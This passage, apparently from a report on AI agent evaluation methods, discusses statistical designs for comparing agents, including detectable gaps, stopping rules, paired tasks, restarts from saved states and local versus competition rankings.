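Confirming a scoring fault usually takes none of them. The shop rescores the suspicious record and runs the do-nothing agent and the reference solution on all 40 tasks. It can stop as soon as one undeserved credit reappears. After the repair, someone should read the nine conversations whose verdicts changed.

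The shop needs live attempts only if the saved record lacks something that the scoring code reads. It could then break the exchange tool on purpose and run B until B fails in the same way. When Kovuru and Jannu turn a failed run into a reusable test, they sensibly require that replaying the failed run reproduces the failure and that a reference run passes.

Comparing agents takes the whole budget. This table uses the variance formula and invented values from earlier (σ_env of 6 points, σ_task of 30 and σ_run of 35). The last column gives the true gap between two agents that each design would detect 80 percent of the time:

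| Question | Design | Standard deviation of the difference | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is B better than A on these 40 tasks? | 2 agents × 40 tasks × 5 runs | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| Is B better than A on similar tasks in this shop? | 2 agents × 200 new tasks | 4.6 | 12.9 |
| The same, with an estimate of luck | 2 agents × 160 new tasks, 40 of them twice | 5.0 | 13.9 |
| Which of the four is best in this shop? | 4 agents × 100 new tasks | 6.5 | 18.3 |
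| Which of the four is best across shops? | 4 agents × 10 shops × 10 tasks | 7.0 | 19.7 |

None of these designs would reliably confirm a 5-point lead, which would take about 1,330 tasks per agent for similar tasks in this shop. The shop should first decide how large a gap would change its choice of supplier. If only a 15-point gap would justify B's price, 200 new tasks are enough. If a 5-point gap would, the shop needs a larger budget or has to choose on other grounds, such as cost.

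To compare A and B, the shop should run both agents on each task close together in time, so that an outage or a model update affects them equally. Repeating 40 of the 160 tasks raises the smallest gap the run can detect by only a point, and it shows how often an agent's result changes between identical attempts. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, tested a similar split on recorded results from a coding benchmark, using one attempt at each of 880 tasks and a second attempt at 220 of them. For 15 of 16 model configurations, their method gave narrower intervals on average than using the same budget on attempts chosen at random. The median reduction in interval width was 31 percent.

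If the shop only wants to find the best agent, it can use the saved run as a first round. D came first in about 1 percent of the draws, so there is little risk in dropping it. Dropping D leaves 133 new tasks for each of the other three agents and lowers the smallest detectable gap from 18.3 to 15.8 points.

Dropping weak candidates in rounds works well with a long list of agents. Srinivasan and Menzies simulated this method with the results of their 34 runs, halving the field after each round. The target was to pick, 80 percent of the time, an affordable agent that the data could not distinguish from the best affordable one. The method met this lenient target for $354, compared with $5,400 for testing everything. Even with a quarter of the full budget, it found the single best agent in only 60.5 percent of cases. The simulation also assumed that evaluators knew the cost of each attempt in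 advance. Without that knowledge, the method was cheapest on four of seven benchmarks instead of leading or tying on all seven.

To support a claim about models in general, the shop should add other shops first, then new tasks, and repeat tasks last. It should also run all four models in at least two harnesses, for example by running half of each shop's tasks in each harness. Two harnesses are too few to show that the models' order holds in most harnesses, but they can reveal an order that reverses from one to the other. Spending the budget in blocks of 40 attempts, with all four models attempting one task from each of the ten shops, keeps the comparison balanced even if the money runs out after seven blocks.

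The shop should set the stopping point before it starts each comparison. If it tested for significance after each of ten blocks and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05, it would falsely find a difference between two equal agents about 19 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. Stopping because the scores seem to have settled is also risky. Srinivasan and Menzies stopped when further attempts seemed unlikely to change any agent's estimated accuracy much, and the share of acceptable choices fell from 76 to 61 percent.

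The shop should also decide in advance what it will write if the result falls short. The winner of Nguyen's third round solved 118 of 512 attempts on the new tasks, compared with 97 for the original agent. The p-value was 0.04, but the threshold fixed beforehand was 0.025, so Nguyen reported the improvement as "not confirmed". The two agents very probably do differ on those tasks, because the gap was 2.9 times the standard deviation expected from luck alone. But the test was meant to show whether the gain would carry over to other code repositories, and the evidence for that was weaker.

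### When repetition costs too much

Nobody will run 160 survival worlds to tell two agents apart, and many evaluators will object that such plans suit a shop with five-minute conversations but not a simulated society that runs for weeks. Other designs need fewer resources, but each depends on an assumption that the report should state.

**Shorter segments.** An evaluator can run many short episodes instead of a few long ones, but this assumes that the early part of a run predicts the outcome. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the decisive event can come at the very last step, an evaluator may learn nothing about the final result from unfinished runs. In Emergence AI's simulated towns, stopping after four days would have captured the collapse of Grok's town, but some of GPT-5-mini's agents might still have been alive. Cutting one long run into pieces doesn't help either, because the pieces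 share a history and count as one run.

**Restarts from saved states.** The evaluator saves the state of the world at an interesting moment and continues from it several times. *ControlScope* (2026), a study of how agents revise their work, ran one of its experiments this way from 36 saved states in 19 tasks. The method assumes that the saved state includes everything that affects what happens next, such as files, memories and the clock. It shows only what agents do once they have reached that point. If half of the variation in outcomes arises before the restart, ten continuations from one state provide only as much information about the average outcome as 1.8 independent runs. Continuing once from each of ten states would give a better estimate of that average.

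**Paired designs.** Testing both agents on the same tasks, as the shop did, also saves attempts. The task scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had a correlation of 0.42, so a paired comparison needs 42 percent fewer tasks for the same precision. This assumes that the tasks are identical. Jarmak abandoned one planned pairing because one agent would have received a modified copy of the code under the same task name.

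The competition that Nguyen entered allowed one submission a day. Detecting a gain of two tasks out of 58 would have taken about ten submissions of each agent, or 20 days. On a local copy of the environment, Nguyen could run a comparison in three hours, with about a seventh of the variance from luck. The local comparison can stand in for the competition only if agents rank the same way in both places, which is uncertain here. The share of tasks that agents solved was three to five times as high locally as in the competition. Two pairs of agents had results from both places, and each pair ranked in the opposite order locally, although chance could explain that.

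If none of these assumptions is reasonable, Jarmak advises narrowing the claim before spending the money. For a two-week run that is too expensive to repeat, that means reporting what happened and leaving out the ranking.
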